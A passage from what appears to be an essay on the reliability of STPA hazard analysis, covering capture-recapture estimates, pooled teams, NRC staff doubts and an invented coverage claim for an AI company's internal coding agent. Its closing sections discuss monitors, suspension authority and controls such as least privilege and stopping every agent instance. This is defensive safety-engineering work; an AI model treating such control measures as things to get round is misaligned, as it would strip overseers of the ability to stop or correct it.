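| Apparent coverage by both companies together | 83% | 98% |

We can't take the rise from 83% to 98% as a measure of improvement. The estimated total at the end is lower than the number of distinct hazards the companies had already listed halfway through. The companies may have merged or deleted entries as their designs changed, and a different auditor did the second matching, but we don't know how much each of these contributed.

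Caseley and colleagues say that the two companies' shared safety standard and similar techniques add to confidence in the results. These similarities make the comparison fairer, but they also make it less likely that the companies' omissions were independent, and the estimate requires independence.

The comparison was still useful to the customer, who told the winning company about some hazards it might have missed. When only one team finds a hazard, the other can add it to its analysis, whatever the true total is. Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for separate human STPA teams, although any organisation with two independent analyses could calculate one.

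### How much pooling helps

A developer who pays for several analyses can combine their results. If each team independently finds a third of the items, *k* teams together find 1 − (2/3)ᵏ of them, by the same reasoning as for the members of a single team. That is 56% for two teams and 87% for five.

The gain is smaller if all the teams have the same blind spots. Suppose 30% of the items lie outside every team's model, perhaps because the customer specified the boundary. Each team still finds a third of all the items, but only from the remaining 70%:

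| Teams | Found, if all items are visible | Found, if 30% lie outside every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 51% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 87% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 70% |

In the second case, even a hundred teams would find no more than 70% of the items. Any-two agreement would still be higher, at about 31%, compared with 20% if all the items were visible. A developer who looked only at agreement would therefore prefer the teams that all miss the same items.

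Pooling the results of real teams also helps less because some hazards are hard for every team to find. A second team will mostly find the obvious hazards again, and later teams will add fewer and fewer new ones. Pooling did work well in the Net-HARMS test, but only when the results were compared with an expert's list.

These figures suggest that variety among teams matters more than their number. Two teams that draw their own boundaries, have different backgrounds and use different software may together find more than five teams that all start from the same diagram.

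### The doubts of NRC staff

The NRC staff who tried STPA in 2021 liked it and thought it complemented their existing reviews well. But they had serious doubts about one possible use of it, which they explained in their own section of Thomas's report on the exercises.

The staff were concerned about safety systems without design diversity. Design diversity means having a second system of a different design, so that the same flaw is unlikely to disable both. An applicant might leave out the second system and base its safety argument substantially on the claim that an STPA, or a similar analysis, had identified all the significant hazards. If the analysts had missed a hazard, there might be nothing else to protect the plant.

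The staff wrote that they would need as much assurance from such an application as the NRC's current criteria provide, plus a margin to make up for their lack of expertise with the method. They gave several reasons why this would be difficult.

The staff said that the analysis depends on the competence of the team, and that they would need substantial hands-on experience to learn how sensitive the results are to it. They had no criteria for judging who is qualified to perform or check an STPA, and suggested that the NRC's licensing of reactor operators could serve as a model.

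The problem extends to suppliers. A plant's owner may rely on a hazard analysis by the company that makes a component, and that company may rely on another company's analysis. The NRC would have to judge the competence of analysts and auditors at each of these companies, and it lacked criteria specific enough to do so.

Even with a perfect list of hazards, someone must still show that the finished system meets the requirements the STPA produced. The staff believed that current verification practice would be inadequate for this in a system without design diversity, and said it was unclear what other evidence they would need.

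These views came from people who had just taken an introductory course, and some of the doubts are about the NRC's inexperience more than the method. More training and better guidance could resolve those doubts. The dependence on competence is harder to remove, because the studies of variability give no reason to think experts' results would be nearly identical.

Rebstock (2022), an NRC researcher, reached a similar conclusion the following year in *Hazard Analysis*. He describes modern hazard analysis as a formal way of generating questions about a system, with no guarantee that the questions are complete or the answers correct. A reviewer can show that a statement is wrong, he writes, but "proof that nothing is missing can be elusive". He therefore considers the team's training, skill and commitment paramount, and wants applicants to provide evidence of them.

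Rebstock also writes that hazard analysis may be the only way to get adequate assurance for digital systems of more than trivial complexity. If so, regulators can't simply reject safety arguments that rely on it. They have to decide how far to trust an incomplete analysis and what other evidence the argument needs.

### Whether results need to agree

Supporters of STPA can reply that the method exists to improve designs, so different teams don't need to produce identical results. Leveson writes in the handbook that engineers can't assure safety into a system and must design it in. She criticises projects that treat safety as something to argue for once the design is finished. Carlucci and colleagues' point about keeping judgements open to inspection also supports this reply.

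This is a good reply when the aim is to find flaws. If a team discovers that a lander's software will mistake the unfolding of its legs for a landing, engineers can confirm the flaw by testing the software, whether or not a second team would have found it. If two teams each find ten real flaws and have none in common, their any-two agreement is zero, but the engineers can fix 20 flaws instead of the ten they could have fixed if the teams had agreed perfectly.

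Rebstock gives a similar defence. He says it's reasonable to expect a formal analysis to reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden, and to lead to a better design than the developers would have produced without it. The industry trials provide some evidence for this, since STPA teams found flaws that earlier reviews had missed.

Each flaw that a team finds can stand on its own evidence, but a developer's claim that no significant hazards remain depends on the search having been thorough. If a second team finds ten more flaws, the first team's findings are as useful as before, but its claim to have found everything was false. When separate teams' lists differ greatly in substance, a single list is poor evidence of completeness, even if nobody has found an error in it.

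A published control structure lets an informed reader notice that customers are missing, or that nobody has the authority to suspend an agent. This is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion. But readers can only notice that people or organisations are missing if they know about them, and outsiders often don't know who does what inside an AI company.

Variability also makes it harder for a developer to show progress using STPA. Suppose one team finds 40 UCAs without safeguards one year, and a different team finds 25 the next. The system may have become safer, or the second team may have searched less thoroughly or drawn a less detailed diagram. To find out which, the developer could have both teams analyze both versions of the system, or at least check what happened to each of the original 40 UCAs.

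No method can prove that nothing is missing, so it is unfair to demand this of STPA. This is a reason to make a weaker claim of coverage, and the developer can then use other evidence to support the parts of the safety argument that STPA cannot.

### A coverage claim for an AI developer

An AI company could use STPA in its safety case. For a company whose own staff use a coding agent, a claim that fits the evidence might look like this (the details are invented):

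> Two teams separately applied STPA to our internal use of the coding agent. Both included the agent, its monitors, the engineers who use it and the managers who can suspend it. Each team examined every control action in its own control structure for all four types of unsafe control action. One team found 20 unsafe control actions and the other found 30, with 10 in common. We have tested safeguards for 37 of the 40 and give our reasons for accepting the other three. The analyses do not cover customers' use of the model or attacks by outsiders. We also expect that the teams missed some hazards within the boundary. This claim applies to the model version and permissions listed in the appendix, and we will review it before changing either.

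This makes the cell claim outright, but not the model claim or the system claim. It gives the raw counts but doesn't estimate the percentage of hazards found, because two teams are too few for a reliable estimate. The company could still use capture-recapture internally as a warning. If the estimate suggested that many items were missing, it would be worth looking again, but an estimate that most had been found would not justify stopping.

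So that readers can judge the claim, the company should also publish both control structures, along with the reasons for leaving anyone out. If the structures contain secrets, it should show both the structures and the reasons to an independent reviewer instead. It should keep each team's list from before the two teams talked, and state the rule for matching items. Otherwise nobody can tell whether "10 in common" reflects similar findings or generous matching.

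The company should also describe the teams' training and experience and everything the teams shared, including documents, facilitators and language models. If both teams asked the same model for UCAs, the 10 items they both found may be weak evidence of how thorough they were. At least one person on each team should know the agent and its monitors in detail, but the teams need to be independent enough of the developers to criticise the design.

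The safety case needs test results for the 37 safeguards. A table entry such as "the monitor alerts an engineer" is only a plan until someone has checked that the alert arrives in time and the engineer acts on it.

Incidents provide a further check that doesn't depend on comparing analysts. Whenever the agent does something harmful or nearly does, someone outside the original teams can look for a matching entry in the lists as they stood before the incident. If three incidents out of ten have no match, the analysis has missed a substantial share of the problems that occur in practice. Finding a match for every incident would be weaker evidence about coverage, because the most serious hazards may be too rare to have caused an incident yet.

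By making this claim, the company accepts that some hazards are probably missing, so it needs safeguards that work even against unlisted hazards. It could give the agent only the permissions that each task requires, keep copies of the code that the agent can't alter, and make sure people can stop every instance at once. These measures need their own tests, and the company should rely on them more heavily in its safety case the more harm an unlisted hazard could do.
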